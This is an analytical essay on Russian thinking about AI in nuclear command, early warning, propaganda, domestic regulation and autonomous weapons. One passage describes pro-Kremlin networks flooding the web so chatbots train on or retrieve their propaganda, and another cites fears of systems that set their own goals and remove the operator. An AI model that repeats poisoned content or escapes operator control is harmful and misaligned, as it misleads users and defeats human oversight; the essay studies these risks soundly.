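In an article for the Russian International Affairs Council from around 2019, Moscow researcher Dmitry Stefanovich describes where the nuclear forces use AI or hope to use it. Early-warning software could estimate an attack's size, source and likely damage, and perhaps the attacker's intentions. It could then help commanders move mobile missiles out of danger and plan retaliation with the surviving weapons.

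Some of the published work is much more modest. Stefanovich mentions a neural network that predicts how long missile parts will last. The missile forces want it because they keep extending the service life of old equipment, but its designers tested it in 2018 on air conditioners. Another project, from 2015, modeled automated supply for mobile missile units in wartime. It was supposed to improve communications under jamming and reduce how much information units had to send.

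Oleg Shakirov's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (European Leadership Network, 2023) is a wider survey. It finds two groups of authors who seldom overlap: military specialists, who write about equipment and procedures, and international relations scholars, who write about diplomacy and stability. One worry in this literature is that an enemy could use AI-enabled drones against nuclear forces or their command posts. The survey was published a year and a half before the Ukrainian raid on the bombers.

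The specialists want software to do more of the work but not to make the final decision. A summary of the survey on the study site Knowt includes several of their views. Lieutenant Colonel Andrei Zhuravlev argues that people can no longer process all the images that modern radars produce and that neural networks should do it. Yuri Anoshko, who runs a company that makes warning systems, accepts AI for calculations and for diagnosing faults in radar stations. But he insists that people must decide what the warning data mean, because a software error could have irreversible consequences, and he cites the film *Terminator*. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, calls the system that delivers launch orders "automated" but not "automatic," because a person must give the order that the machines transmit.

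In March 2022, for example, Russian radars and command posts automatically detected a missile launch, apparently by North Korea. Duty officers then analysed the missile's flight before making "the final decision on the validity of the launch", according to an account in Shakirov's survey. This was a fairly easy case, because a single North Korean missile did not threaten Russia and the officers were not under time pressure.

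Officers who sell or command these systems have an obvious reason to reassure the public, but their statements are consistent with those of other nuclear powers. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, found that all five of the older nuclear states want AI for early detection of threats and all promise human oversight, though it is unclear whether they mean the same thing by it. Stefanovich worries that an officer could keep the right to decide while basing every judgement on a machine's conclusions. For example, an officer with eight minutes left and a screen that shows a 96 per cent probability of attack would still make the decision, but would have little other evidence to weigh against that estimate. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a similar danger, that leaders will have false confidence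 in the information they receive.

Air defence needs even faster reactions, because low-flying cruise missiles may appear on radar only shortly before they hit. This helps to explain why Russian officers accept more automation there. A false alarm is also less dangerous in air defence, where it might waste a missile on a flock of birds, than in nuclear command, where it could start a war that destroys both countries.

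### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand", in the 1980s so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. In the usual account, the leadership switches the system on during a crisis. It then looks for signs of nuclear explosions on the country's territory and checks whether it can still contact the high command. If there have been explosions and nobody answers, launch authority passes to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew can launch rockets that carry a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcast launch orders as they fly over the country. Kristensen and colleagues report that a missile regiment at Yurya, north-east of Moscow, operates a system called Sirena-M that probably does this job. They report that it recently replaced an older version, so Russia has kept this backup and modernised it.

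In this account, Perimeter is semi-automatic because a person still makes the final decision. In comments reported by Fox News, Bendett says the fact that Russia still has the system suggests it prefers such systems to fully automated ones. That seems reasonable, though the details are secret and a design from the 1980s is limited evidence of what officers would choose today.

Perimeter may even make a hasty launch less likely. A president who knows that retaliation will follow his death can wait to see whether a warning is real. Without the system, he might feel that he had to launch at once or lose the chance. But Perimeter protects only the order to launch and cannot help if the attack has destroyed the missiles, so it reduces the fear of decapitation more than the fear of a disarming strike.

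Horowitz and colleagues argue that states that doubt their ability to retaliate will accept riskier automation than states that feel secure. Russia partly fits this pattern. It built Perimeter and has developed Poseidon, an unmanned nuclear torpedo, but as far as outsiders can tell, it has kept people in charge of launch. Stefanovich considered a fully automatic retaliatory strike technically feasible, and warned that handing authority to machines might return to the agenda if strategic stability deteriorated quickly. Stability has since deteriorated, with the war in Ukraine, the end of New START and the start of Golden Dome, but no public evidence shows that Russia has taken this step.

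### New nuclear weapons

Russia has also designed weapons to get past missile defences. The Sarmat is a heavy missile that can reportedly fly over either pole, so it could approach the United States from the south. Avangard is a warhead that glides and manoeuvres at very high speed. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with, in theory, an enormous range. Poseidon would approach the coast underwater.

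Their record is mixed. Russia planned to introduce Sarmat in 2018, but a test in September 2024 badly damaged its silo, and the missile's second known successful flight came only on 12 May 2026. Burevestnik failed nearly a dozen tests, and an attempt to recover one from the sea killed five scientists and two soldiers. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater*, an essay in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, counts Poseidon and Sarmat among Russian "wonder weapons" that do not perform as advertised. That judgment now seems too harsh on Sarmat, though the May test alone does not show that the missile is reliable.

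More importantly, Russia may not need these weapons. If American defences could stop only a handful of ordinary warheads, an underwater drone adds little. According to Knowt's summary, the Russian arms control expert Vladimir Dvorkin has made this argument about Poseidon and worried that the drone would feed an arms race. A southern route doesn't guarantee surprise either. A large radar in Florida faces south, and the United States could move ships with interceptors into position. However, *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* argues that weapons which reliably get past a defence can strengthen stability, because their owner has less reason to fear losing its ability to retaliate.

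Two less spectacular missile designs may address the threats in the calculation better than a torpedo would. The planned Yars-M reportedly gives each warhead its own small engine, so the warheads separate earlier and an interceptor has less time to hit them all at once. Karakaev said in 2023 that another future mobile missile would emphasise stealth.

### The argument for striking first

Some Russian strategists argue that if the side that attacks first gains a decisive advantage, Russia must be ready to attack before the Americans do. Velez-Green traces the growth of this argument to the mid-2000s. Its supporters wanted Russia to use long-range conventional weapons, or a limited number of nuclear ones, once an attack on its vital interests seemed imminent.

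They gave three reasons. A painful early blow might persuade Western leaders and voters to stop. Destroying aircraft, bases and command systems could change the correlation of forces enough that NATO would no longer expect to win. And if the war continued, Russia would face a weaker enemy.

The argument depends on knowing that an attack is imminent. Suppose each side believes that the other will strike first if it gets the chance. Russia sends its mobile missiles into the forests for safety, the Americans notice and raise the alert level of their bombers, and Russian officers take the alert as confirmation that the Americans plan to strike. Both sides can then conclude that an attack is imminent, although neither had planned one.

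The Kremlin has not publicly adopted preemption. CNAS's *Russian Strategists Debate Preemption as Defense Against NATO Surprise Attack* (2018) concluded that the Kremlin had apparently rejected the idea so far, and noted that successive military doctrines did not include it. In December 2022 Putin told reporters that Russia might consider adopting what he described as the American concept of a disarming strike. He may have been trying to frighten Western governments at a difficult point in the war. The 2024 nuclear doctrine allows Russia to use nuclear weapons first in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens its sovereignty or territory, but none of the published conditions refers to an attack that Russia only expects.

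### How fear changes the meaning of an alarm

Launch on warning and pre-emption both require someone to judge whether an attack is real. Better sensors help less than one might expect, because how people interpret an alarm also depends on how likely they thought an attack was beforehand.

Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without one, or about once every three years. In calm times, officers put the chance of an attack on any given day at 1 in 100,000. Over ten million such days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. About 99 of every 10,100 alarms would be real, so the chance of an attack on a day with an alarm would be about 1 per cent.

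In a severe crisis, the same officers might put the chance of an attack on a given day at 1 in 100. Over 10,000 such days there would again be 100 attacks and 99 correct alarms, but only about 10 false ones. An alarm would then mean a 91 per cent chance of attack, even though the equipment is the same and the screen may show the same thing.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After an alarm, with 0.1% false alarms | After an alarm, with 0.01% false alarms |
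|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |

The last column shows how AI might help if it cut false alarms by a factor of ten. In calm times, about nine in ten alarms would still be false. A frightened officer can undo the benefit of the better software by starting from a higher estimate of the likelihood of an attack.

A second sensor is more useful. If a satellite raises the alarm in calm times and a radar with the same error rates confirms it, the chance that an attack is under way rises from 1 per cent to about 91 per cent. That holds only if the two sensors fail for different reasons. If both send their data through the same AI model, one mistake in the model could produce both alarms, and the second would add very little evidence. Engineers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train such a model on, so they must rely on tests and simulations, which reflect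 the engineers' own assumptions about how the Americans would attack.

On 1 October 2026, Putin told the annual meeting of the Valdai Club about a false alarm in September 1983, according to Vesti. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty when the warning system reported five missiles coming from the United States. Petrov doubted the report and was right. Putin argued that an algorithm would have treated the data as grounds for a retaliatory strike, whereas people have intuition.

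He was right to value Petrov's judgement, which rested on reasons as well as intuition. Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. A programmer could build both considerations into a machine. But the next false alarm may look wrong in a way no programmer has anticipated, and then it helps to have a person who is allowed to disbelieve the warning.

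### RYAN

The Soviet Union had already tried using a computer to help judge the danger of attack. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced an intelligence programme called RYAN, the Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack". Soviet officers abroad had to watch for signs that the West was preparing a first strike. They were told to count lighted windows at defence ministries late at night, track officials' movements and look for unusual blood drives.

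Historians know much of this from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who also worked for British intelligence. He said many of his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. But Moscow had asked for alarming signs, so they reported them, and Moscow then took the reports as a reason to ask for more.

The KGB also had a computer model that expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength, a computerised version of the correlation of forces. According to a 1990 report by an American presidential advisory board, which the US government released in 2015, analysts fed it some 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data. Soviet leaders considered 60 per cent reasonably safe, but by 1984 the figure had fallen to 45. Its precision was misleading because people had chosen the items and the weights, but it may have seemed more objective than a frightened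 general's judgement.

Such a system can go wrong when officers send alarming reports because headquarters wants them. Suppose analysts believe that each report is twice as likely if the Americans are preparing to attack as if they are not. Ten reports then double the odds of an attack ten times, multiplying them by 1,024, which raises the estimated chance from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. But if officers would send the same ten reports whether or not an attack was coming, the reports are not evidence of an attack, and the estimate should stay at 1 in 100,000.

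The error then affects how a radar alarm is interpreted. A single alarm raises an estimated 1 in 100,000 chance of attack to 1 per cent, but it raises a 1 in 100 chance to 91 per cent. Ten worthless reports about lighted windows could therefore make a false alarm look like a real attack.

Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were in 1983, and some think the KGB was still setting up RYAN at the time. The Soviet Union did not attack, and Petrov's superiors did not act on the warning on his screen. Still, RYAN's method had a weakness that a modern version could share. An AI system can read far more reports than the KGB's analysts could, but if it learns from officers who know what Moscow wants to hear, it will repeat their bias across many more reports.

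Independent evidence is the best protection against this, and Russia and the United States now have less of it. New START required them to exchange data on their strategic forces and let each side inspect the other's bases, where inspectors could at least report that nothing unusual was happening. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in 2023, and the treaty's end in February 2026 removed the legal basis for resuming inspections.

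## Fear of foreign influence on the Russian population

Russian officials also fear a slower attack than a disarming strike, in which foreigners use news, films, social media and now chatbots to turn Russians against their own government. This is the psychological side of information confrontation. According to Edmonds and colleagues, Russian leaders believe their country is in a continuous low-level conflict, mainly with the United States, over what information reaches each society and how it affects people's attitudes toward their leaders.

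Russia's concern about foreign influence on its population predates chatbots. In 2011 the Defence Ministry published a definition of information war that covered both damage to computer systems and mass psychological manipulation of a population to destabilise its state. Under this definition, a foreign power can wage information war without hacking any computers.

Other governments share some of this worry. The US Congress passed a law in 2024 to make TikTok's Chinese owner sell the app's American business, partly because members feared that Beijing could manipulate what Americans saw. Russian doctrine goes further by treating a fall in citizens' opinion of the leadership as a loss of security in itself.

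### From foreign content to lost sovereignty

Russian officials fear that foreign content will lower Russians' opinion of their leadership and lead some of them to protest. They fear the protests would then grow until the government lost control and was replaced by one that did what foreigners wanted. They think this has already happened in the colour revolutions.

In *For Russia, AI and "Traditional Values" are Part of the Same Security* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the analyst Anna Varfolomeeva traces the official response to foreign influence back to 10 December 2011, when tens of thousands of people gathered on Bolotnaya Square in Moscow after fraud in a parliamentary election. The demonstrators were young and organised online, and she argues that Putin concluded Western values had become a way to bring down governments. The Military Doctrine of 2014 then included information activity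 that undermines "historical, spiritual and patriotic traditions", above all among the young. Varfolomeeva describes this as a military threat, but the doctrine lists it among internal "military dangers", a milder category for conditions that could grow into a threat.

The events of January 2021 come closest to what Russian officials fear, which is foreign influence leading to unrest. Police arrested the opposition leader Alexei Navalny when he returned to Moscow. Two days later, his team published a film on YouTube about a Black Sea palace that it said belonged to Putin. The film drew more than 100 million views within ten days, and people protested in cities across the country. Russians had made the film, and many protesters came out because of the arrest, so the foreign contribution was mainly the website. A security official could still point to an American website, damage to the president's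 reputation and unrest.

Research on the 2011 protests also casts doubt on the idea that attitudes must change before people protest. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) compared Russian cities where the social network VK had spread widely with cities where it had not. To account for other differences between cities, the study used the fact that VK caught on early in the home towns of students who had been at university with its founder. It found that 10 per cent more VK users raised the number of protesters by 19 per cent. Yet support for the government was, if anything, higher where VK was more common. The network seems to have helped people who were already angry find each other and agree on a time and place. Because VK is Russian, blocking foreign content would not have prevented this.

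### What officials have said about AI

The most dramatic early statement came from Nikolai Patrushev, who in 2019 compared AI and other new technologies with weapons of mass destruction. He was calling for rules on the military use of new technology, so he may have been thinking more of weapons than of propaganda. But Edmonds and colleagues cite his statement as an example of how Russians compare information operations with real weapons.

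Putin was clearer about the population in a video address to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2020, which Edmonds and colleagues misdate to 2002. He warned that digital technologies could spread out of control and reach non-state groups. He also wanted AI rules that would protect traditions, law and morality as well as guard against technical dangers.

In 2021, D. G. Evstafiev and Andrei Ilnitsky wrote in *Military Thought* that digital technologies and AI were "active tools for the de-sovereignization" of Russia. "De-sovereignization" makes sense here only under the Russian leadership's broad idea of sovereignty, which includes keeping foreign influence away from the population. Under that idea, a country could lose sovereignty without losing territory if enough of its citizens came to think as foreigners wished.

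Since 2023 Putin has applied this idea to language models. Meduza's *‘Cancellation in the digital space’* (2023) reports that in November that year he called Western models "xenophobic" and accused them of cancelling Russian culture. TASS's *Russia cannot allow critical dependence on foreign AI technologies — Putin* reports that two years later he said such models could influence people's worldviews and shape "the semantic space of entire countries". On 26 November 2026 he told the AI Journey conference in Moscow that a model trained on foreign values quietly suggests them to millions of people and forms their consciousness, Kommersant reported. He called this a matter of sovereignty over "our thinking".

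### "Mental" warfare

Ilnitsky, who was an adviser to the defence minister, supplied the theory behind much of this language. He argued in 2021 that ordinary war destroys an enemy's soldiers and cyber war destroys its infrastructure, while "mental" war destroys a nation's idea of itself, and its effects may take a generation to appear. He describes an attack on a whole people, whereas Chinese writers on cognitive warfare concentrate on an enemy's decision-makers.

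Bazavluk and Kovalev define mental warfare as hostile action that transfers one nation's values, ideals and way of life to another. They suggest that a "mental intrusion" has taken place if traits of the first nation appear in the second. This is a poor test because it relies only on the result, and countries voluntarily copy one another all the time. Sushi became an everyday food in Moscow in the 2000s without any Japanese operation, and Russians who learned English mostly did so because it was useful.

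Other Russian scholars make the theory even harder to disprove. Bazavluk and Kovalev cite I. F. Kefeli and N. A. Komleva, who think that the target society does not notice the aggression because the aggressor "gently encourages" it to change itself. If nobody can see the attack and its effects take a generation, the lack of evidence today does not count for or against the theory. That makes mental warfare a weak explanation of how Russian society has changed. Its proponents may still sincerely believe it, and it has practical consequences. Varfolomeeva cites a 2023 article in *Military Thought* that recommends that military academies train future officers to resist foreign psychological influence.

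### What AI adds

The Russian debate about AI and propaganda is vague. In 2021 Edmonds and colleagues found that most Russian writers said only that AI would make existing tools more effective. The changes they feared are easier to judge one at a time.

AI lets propagandists produce more. If one person can write 50 posts a day but can check 500 written by a model, output rises tenfold. Russians do not spend more time reading as a result, so most of the extra posts will compete with each other. Sopo Gelava of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, who studies the same change in Russian campaigns abroad, says in World Finance's *Russia's other AI war* that AI has made disinformation much easier to scale but has not revolutionized it.

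AI also makes it easier to tailor messages to individuals. An operator could send a conscript's mother in Buryatia a message about her son's regiment and a Moscow programmer one about emigration. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Artificial Intelligence in the Kremlin's Information Warfare* cites experts at MGIMO, the Russian university that trains diplomats, who say the West's aims include changing how the public thinks and creating prejudice against government actions. The centre is a Ukrainian advocacy group, but here it is reporting what Russians wrote.

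Forgery is the most visible danger, because software can now imitate a leader's face and voice well enough to fool a hurried listener.

Chatbots worry Putin because they could change minds without any foreign official giving an order. A model learns from large amounts of text, and its developers then train it further on examples of answers they consider good. Suppose a Russian pupil asks an American model who owns Crimea. Most of the English-language text it learned from calls Crimea Ukrainian territory, and its developers had no reason to train it to answer differently, so its answer will probably contradict the pupil's textbook. Because he asked the question himself, he may trust the answer more than he would trust a leaflet. Mikhail Mishustin, the Russian prime minister, said in 2024 that ChatGPT and Sber's GigaChat had "a different understanding of good and evil".

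### Rating a false Putin

In a 2019 interview with the Foreign Ministry's journal *International Affairs*, the Russian scholar Evgeny Pashentsev proposed classifying these threats on a scale with four parameters. A broadcast of 5 June 2023 is a useful test case for it. Hackers broke into radio and television channels in Russian regions near Ukraine and played a false address by Putin. In it, he appeared to say that Ukrainian troops had invaded, declare martial law in three border regions, tell residents to evacuate and announce a general mobilisation. The Kremlin's spokesman quickly called the address a fake.

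| Parameter | Pashentsev's range | The false address |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial coverage | Local, regional, global | Regional |
| Degree of damage | Insignificant, significant, large, catastrophic | Insignificant |
| Speed of propagation | Slow, fast, "impetuous" (extremely fast) | Impetuous |
| Form of distribution | Open, hidden | Open, from a hidden source |

The last rating shows one problem with the scale, which has no separate category for a speech that everyone could hear but whose makers hid their identity. Damage is even harder to rate because Pashentsev's four terms have no thresholds. There were no reports of a mass flight from the border, and the authorities soon regained control of the channels. Damage could also include listeners' doubts about the next genuine announcement, but nobody has measured those.

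The scale also omits timing, which matters too. Fighters based in Ukraine had been raiding the Belgorod region for two weeks, which made an invasion believable. Less than three weeks after the broadcast, the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent an armed column towards Moscow. A convincing false order from Putin during that advance could have done real harm, even with the same coverage, speed and form as the broadcast.

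### How much do such messages persuade?

Russian authors seldom quantify foreign influence. Experiments by Western researchers give some idea of what is plausible, though two from 2026 seem at first to conflict.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. These results support the Russian fear of foreign influence, especially because donating is an action and not just a survey answer.

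Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to what Putin describes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 3,160 people used a chatbot that covertly argued against their opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their views had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 21 points.

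The two results are compatible because AI can be very persuasive when someone discusses a subject with it directly, but much less so when it inserts an argument into a conversation about something else. Putin is worried about this subtler persuasion, which had the smaller effect.

Suppose ten million Russians use a foreign chatbot that covertly argues against one government policy. If a shift of one percentage point means that one user in a hundred changes sides, 100,000 people would do so after two months. That is fewer than one in a thousand Russians. They would be spread across the country with no way of knowing about each other, and opposing a policy is a much smaller step than joining a protest. If the chatbot instead argued openly with each user once, the same calculation would give 2.1 million people. But the authorities would hear about such a chatbot and could try to block it.

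Personal targeting may add little to a message's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found that messages GPT-4 tailored to each reader were no more persuasive overall than its general ones. Models have improved since then, so this result may be out of date.

Evidence outside the laboratory also points to small effects, and much of it concerns a Russian campaign. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied Americans who had seen Twitter posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency, Prigozhin's "troll factory", before the 2016 presidential election. One per cent of users received 70 per cent of the exposure, and most of that group already strongly supported the Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

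The evidence makes it look unlikely that covert foreign messages would soon produce unrest, but it doesn't rule out a slow change in values. Eight weeks is too short to show changes over a generation, and views on an economic policy may not change in the same way as national identity. A chatbot that someone has used since childhood may also influence him in ways that no experiment has yet measured.

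### Anxiety and frustration in Russian online chats

Antonio Giustozzi studied online chats among Russian AI enthusiasts for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank. His 2025 paper, *Can AI help Russia Decisively Improve its Information War Against the West?*, finds "a clear anxiety" among them about how good the West is at AI. They believed that Ukrainian and Western agencies were running coordinated psychological operations to weaken Russian morale. They cited supposedly AI-made recordings of phone calls between soldiers and their relatives, and deepfake videos of Russian officials.

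Giustozzi links this to a worry that followed the 2008 war with Georgia, when the Russian authorities concluded that they were behind their Western rivals in propaganda and feared that this weakness could destabilise the regime. They have invested heavily since then but, in his view, still think they are behind.

The same users complained that GigaChat and YandexGPT responded less well than Western services. Some Russian tools did not even recognise the annexation of Crimea and the Donbas, which Giustozzi attributes to the foreign technology underneath them. Foreign text in the training data could have the same effect. A model run by a Russian company on Russian computers can therefore still give the pupil from the earlier example an answer about Crimea that the Kremlin considers wrong.

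The commentary gives no sample size and does not explain how Giustozzi chose the chats. People who enjoy discussing AI online are also unlikely to be typical of Russians or officials. The commentary is therefore better evidence that the anxiety exists outside the Kremlin than of how common it is.

### The rules on foreign models in late 2026

Russia has no general ban on foreign AI models. In March 2026 the government proposed restricting systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in the name of traditional values, but by June it had backed down. Izvestia's *В России отказались от запрета зарубежных нейросетей* (2026) reported that the final bill left businesses free to choose their technology. According to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026), the new version also dropped a separate category of "trusted" models for government use and a rule limiting the data developers could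 use to train state-approved models.

The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed the law on 8 July, and the government published it on 26 July with Putin's signature. The law allows foreign models but lets the government name cases in which organisations may use only "sovereign" or "national" ones, according to *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026). Most of the law took effect on 1 September 2026. The government can reserve uses for Russian models from 1 March 2027, but systems already operating on that date are exempt until 1 September 2032 if they process and store their data in Russia.

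A ministry that installs a foreign model in February 2027 could therefore keep it for more than five years. If it waits until April, the government may have closed that option. The exemption also has a condition about data. ChatGPT would not qualify because it runs on OpenAI's servers abroad, but a copy of an open Chinese model in a Moscow data centre would. In practice, the exemption favours Chinese models over American ones, although the law does not single out either country.

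Both kinds of approved model must conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A 2022 presidential decree lists these values, which include patriotism, a strong family and the priority of the spiritual over the material. The government still has to decide how to test a model for them. Even if inspectors approved a model's answers to a thousand questions, a user might get a different answer by rewording one of them. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) quotes Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko as saying it was important "to give Russian AI its own color".

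Accounts of the law differ on whether AI-made sound and pictures must be labelled. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) reports that creators must label them, while Interfax and the two lawyers describe the label as optional. Interfax and the lawyers are probably right, since the lawyers discuss the wording in detail and call labelling a right of the user. The difference matters little for forgery, because a forger would ignore a compulsory label.

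By December 2026 the government had not used its main power. In October Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the parliament's newspaper, wrote that the reserved uses could include critical infrastructure. On 26 November SecurityLab reported that the Digital Ministry had named four areas where it wanted to make Russian AI compulsory. The same day Putin sounded more relaxed about ordinary users. He proposed that every smartphone sold in Russia offer a choice of AI models "including" Russian ones, according to Vesti, and he warned against excessive bans.

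Another reason ordinary Russians have limited access to American models is that OpenAI has never officially offered ChatGPT in Russia. Many people reach it through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location and browsing activity.

The law also has a commercial purpose. According to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*, the law's explanatory note refers to the need for YandexGPT and GigaChat to compete with ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek. The law may also offer less protection than it appears to. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) describes almost all major Russian AI systems as based on foreign models. Developers can retrain these models to give approved answers on Crimea or the war, but they are unlikely to find every foreign assumption in them. If Putin is right about how models influence people,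 models classed as "national" may still carry much of the foreign influence he fears.

### Filters and cameras

The state has done more to control the internet than to control chatbots. World Finance cites a January 2026 *Forbes* report that Roskomnadzor, the agency that censors Russian telecommunications, had set aside 2.27 billion roubles ($30 million) for a machine-learning filter. The agency wants the filter to find banned content faster and to restrict VPNs.

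An ordinary filter checks a website's address against a list of banned ones, and a VPN gets around it by sending all traffic encrypted through another computer. Engineers can instead train a machine-learning filter on examples of VPN and ordinary traffic until it can tell them apart by the size and timing of the data packets, without reading their contents. VPN makers then disguise their traffic as something harmless, such as a video call. If the agency tightens the filter to catch them, it will also block some genuine video calls, including those of banks and factories.

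The authorities have also slowed and restricted the messaging service Telegram while promoting Max, a state-backed alternative that they can monitor more easily. If the findings about VK hold for messengers, this policy prevents protests more effectively than censoring a chatbot, because people need a messenger to organise. The policy also suggests that the government is at least as worried about communication among Russians as about foreign influence.

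Street cameras have little to do with foreign content. Yekaterinburg alone planned to install about 1,000 more by the end of June 2026, and software connected to such cameras can recognise people in a crowd. Police use the cameras against ordinary crime, but can also use them to find a demonstrator the day after a march, whatever his reason for joining.

Bendett told World Finance that insulating the population from outside influence has long been a priority of Russian technology policy. He thinks the current restrictions are harming Russia, because its technology sector is small and developers who lose access to foreign applications, databases and algorithms will take longer to finish their projects. The restrictions therefore make it harder to build the Russian models that are supposed to replace foreign ones.

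### Influence operations abroad

Russian scholars also recommend offensive campaigns. Bazavluk and Kovalev cite colleagues who see an opportunity in moving from defence to offence. They also cite A. V. Manoylo, who wants Russia to study the methods it accuses its opponents of using and adopt similar ones. These scholars believe the United States started the confrontation, so they can regard a Russian campaign abroad as self-defence. The Russian government usually denies running such campaigns.

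In July 2024 the American, Canadian and Dutch authorities described one such operation. According to Ukraine Crisis Media Center, they found that people connected with the state broadcaster RT had used an AI-assisted program called Meliorator. It created fake social media users of various nationalities, who posted on X about the United States, Poland, Germany, Ukraine and other countries. The American Justice Department identified 968 accounts, a small number on a network with hundreds of millions of users, though investigators may have found only part of the operation.

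In a more recent case in Moldova, Gelava's colleagues found a group of TikTok accounts that appeared to coordinate AI-made content against President Maia Sandu and her party, and encouraged people to join protests. The accounts had 158,556 followers and more than 26.3 million interactions, such as likes and comments, or about 11 for each of Moldova's roughly 2.4 million residents. Some of the interactions probably came from abroad or from automated accounts, and a like does not show that anyone changed their mind. World Finance does not explain what connects the accounts to the Russian state.

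Gelava also warns that such campaigns are becoming harder to spot. Clumsy grammar used to give them away, but translation software now adapts the text to local usage.

Other operations target chatbots. World Finance reports that a network of pro-Kremlin websites has flooded the internet with millions of pieces of propaganda, hoping that AI companies will train their models on them or that chatbots will find them when they search for answers. NewsGuard, an American company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots and found that they repeated Russian disinformation in about a third of cases. But its testers asked about false stories they knew were circulating, and people who ask about unrelated subjects will seldom see those stories. These operations try to put Russian values into foreign chatbots, which is the same kind of influence that Putin says he fears from Western models.

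Some Russian operators even use the American systems that the government wanted to restrict. Varfolomeeva describes OpenAI's discovery that a network linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin military blog, had used ChatGPT to write posts in Russian, English and Spanish for audiences in Africa and elsewhere. She thinks Russia has a single strategy of protecting its own people's shared beliefs while weakening those of its opponents. She admits that separate agencies with similar ideas could produce the same pattern without a common plan.

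Giustozzi is sceptical about what AI can achieve for Moscow. He thinks the Wagner Group, Prigozhin's mercenary company, succeeded in Africa because it worked with local media and popular local figures, and Russia has few such partners in Europe or North America. He also doubts that Russian operations decided the 2016 American election or the 2024 Romanian one, and thinks Western media have exaggerated their power. A Moldovan or German official who finds a network of false accounts still has to assume that somebody wants to harm his country, whether or not the network's operators think they are defending their own.

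## Human control and the expectation of full autonomy

Russian military writers want machines that react faster than people. Edmonds and colleagues at CNA found that Russians writing between 2018 and 2021 recognised the technical problems and ethical risks of fully autonomous weapons, which would find, choose and attack targets without human involvement. Yet these writers also tended to treat such weapons as inevitable. The CNA team tentatively suggested that this sense of inevitability came from what Russians believed the United States and China intended to build.

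### What officials and officers said

The main statements come from the CNA study and from Nadibaidze.

| Date | Speaker | Position |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Yuri Borisov, deputy defence minister | New technology will not work without people |
| 2018 | Vasily Burenok and two co-authors | Future systems might set their own goals and remove the operator |
| February 2019 | Sergei Abramov of Rostec, the state arms group | A weapon may choose a target, but a person must be certain before switching on full autonomy |
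| April 2020 | Vitaly Davydov, Advanced Research Foundation | Robots will replace soldiers, but a person will set their tasks and control them |
| December 2020 | Vladimir Putin | AI systems are "faithful assistants" that people must ultimately control |
| January 2021 | Vladimir Zarudnitsky, head of the General Staff's academy | Greater autonomy is inevitable, so Russia must plan for it |
| May 2021 | Sergei Shoigu, defence minister | Russia has begun producing robots that can fight on their own |

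Zarudnitsky expected armies to move from "robot control" to "setting tasks for the robot". Suppose a robot is guarding a bridge. Under remote control, an operator watches through its camera and fires its gun. If he only sets the task, he orders the robot to stop enemy vehicles, and it decides which vehicles are hostile. A person still gives the order, so Zarudnitsky was predicting much less human control but not necessarily an end to it.

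Borisov's claim is less reassuring than it sounds. He reasoned that new technology cannot work without people because they create it, but people also create landmines, which can kill decades after the soldiers who laid them have left.

Putin predicted in 2020 that weapons using AI would largely decide future battles, but said that AI would never replace people. He also ruled out an AI president, saying that a machine has no heart, soul or conscience. He showed the same respect for the technology and trust in people in the autumn of 2026, when he spoke about AI's new independence and Petrov's judgement in 1983.

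Burenok's 2018 article contains both attitudes. He and his co-authors feared systems that set their own goals. They also doubted that AI could replace a commander, because armies have too little data to train it to find ingenious or risky solutions. Yet they also imagined ground robots and swarms of drones working together to find and target enemy soldiers in cities. By April 2021, Burenok was warning mainly about machines that plan their own behaviour.

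### The argument for inevitability

Edmonds and colleagues do not quote any Russian author who sets out the whole argument step by step. Its most plausible form is:

1. The United States and China intend to build weapons that fight without human control.
2. An army that keeps people in control of its weapons will lose to one that does not.
3. No treaty will stop the Americans and the Chinese.
4. Russia will therefore have to build such weapons too, whatever the risks.

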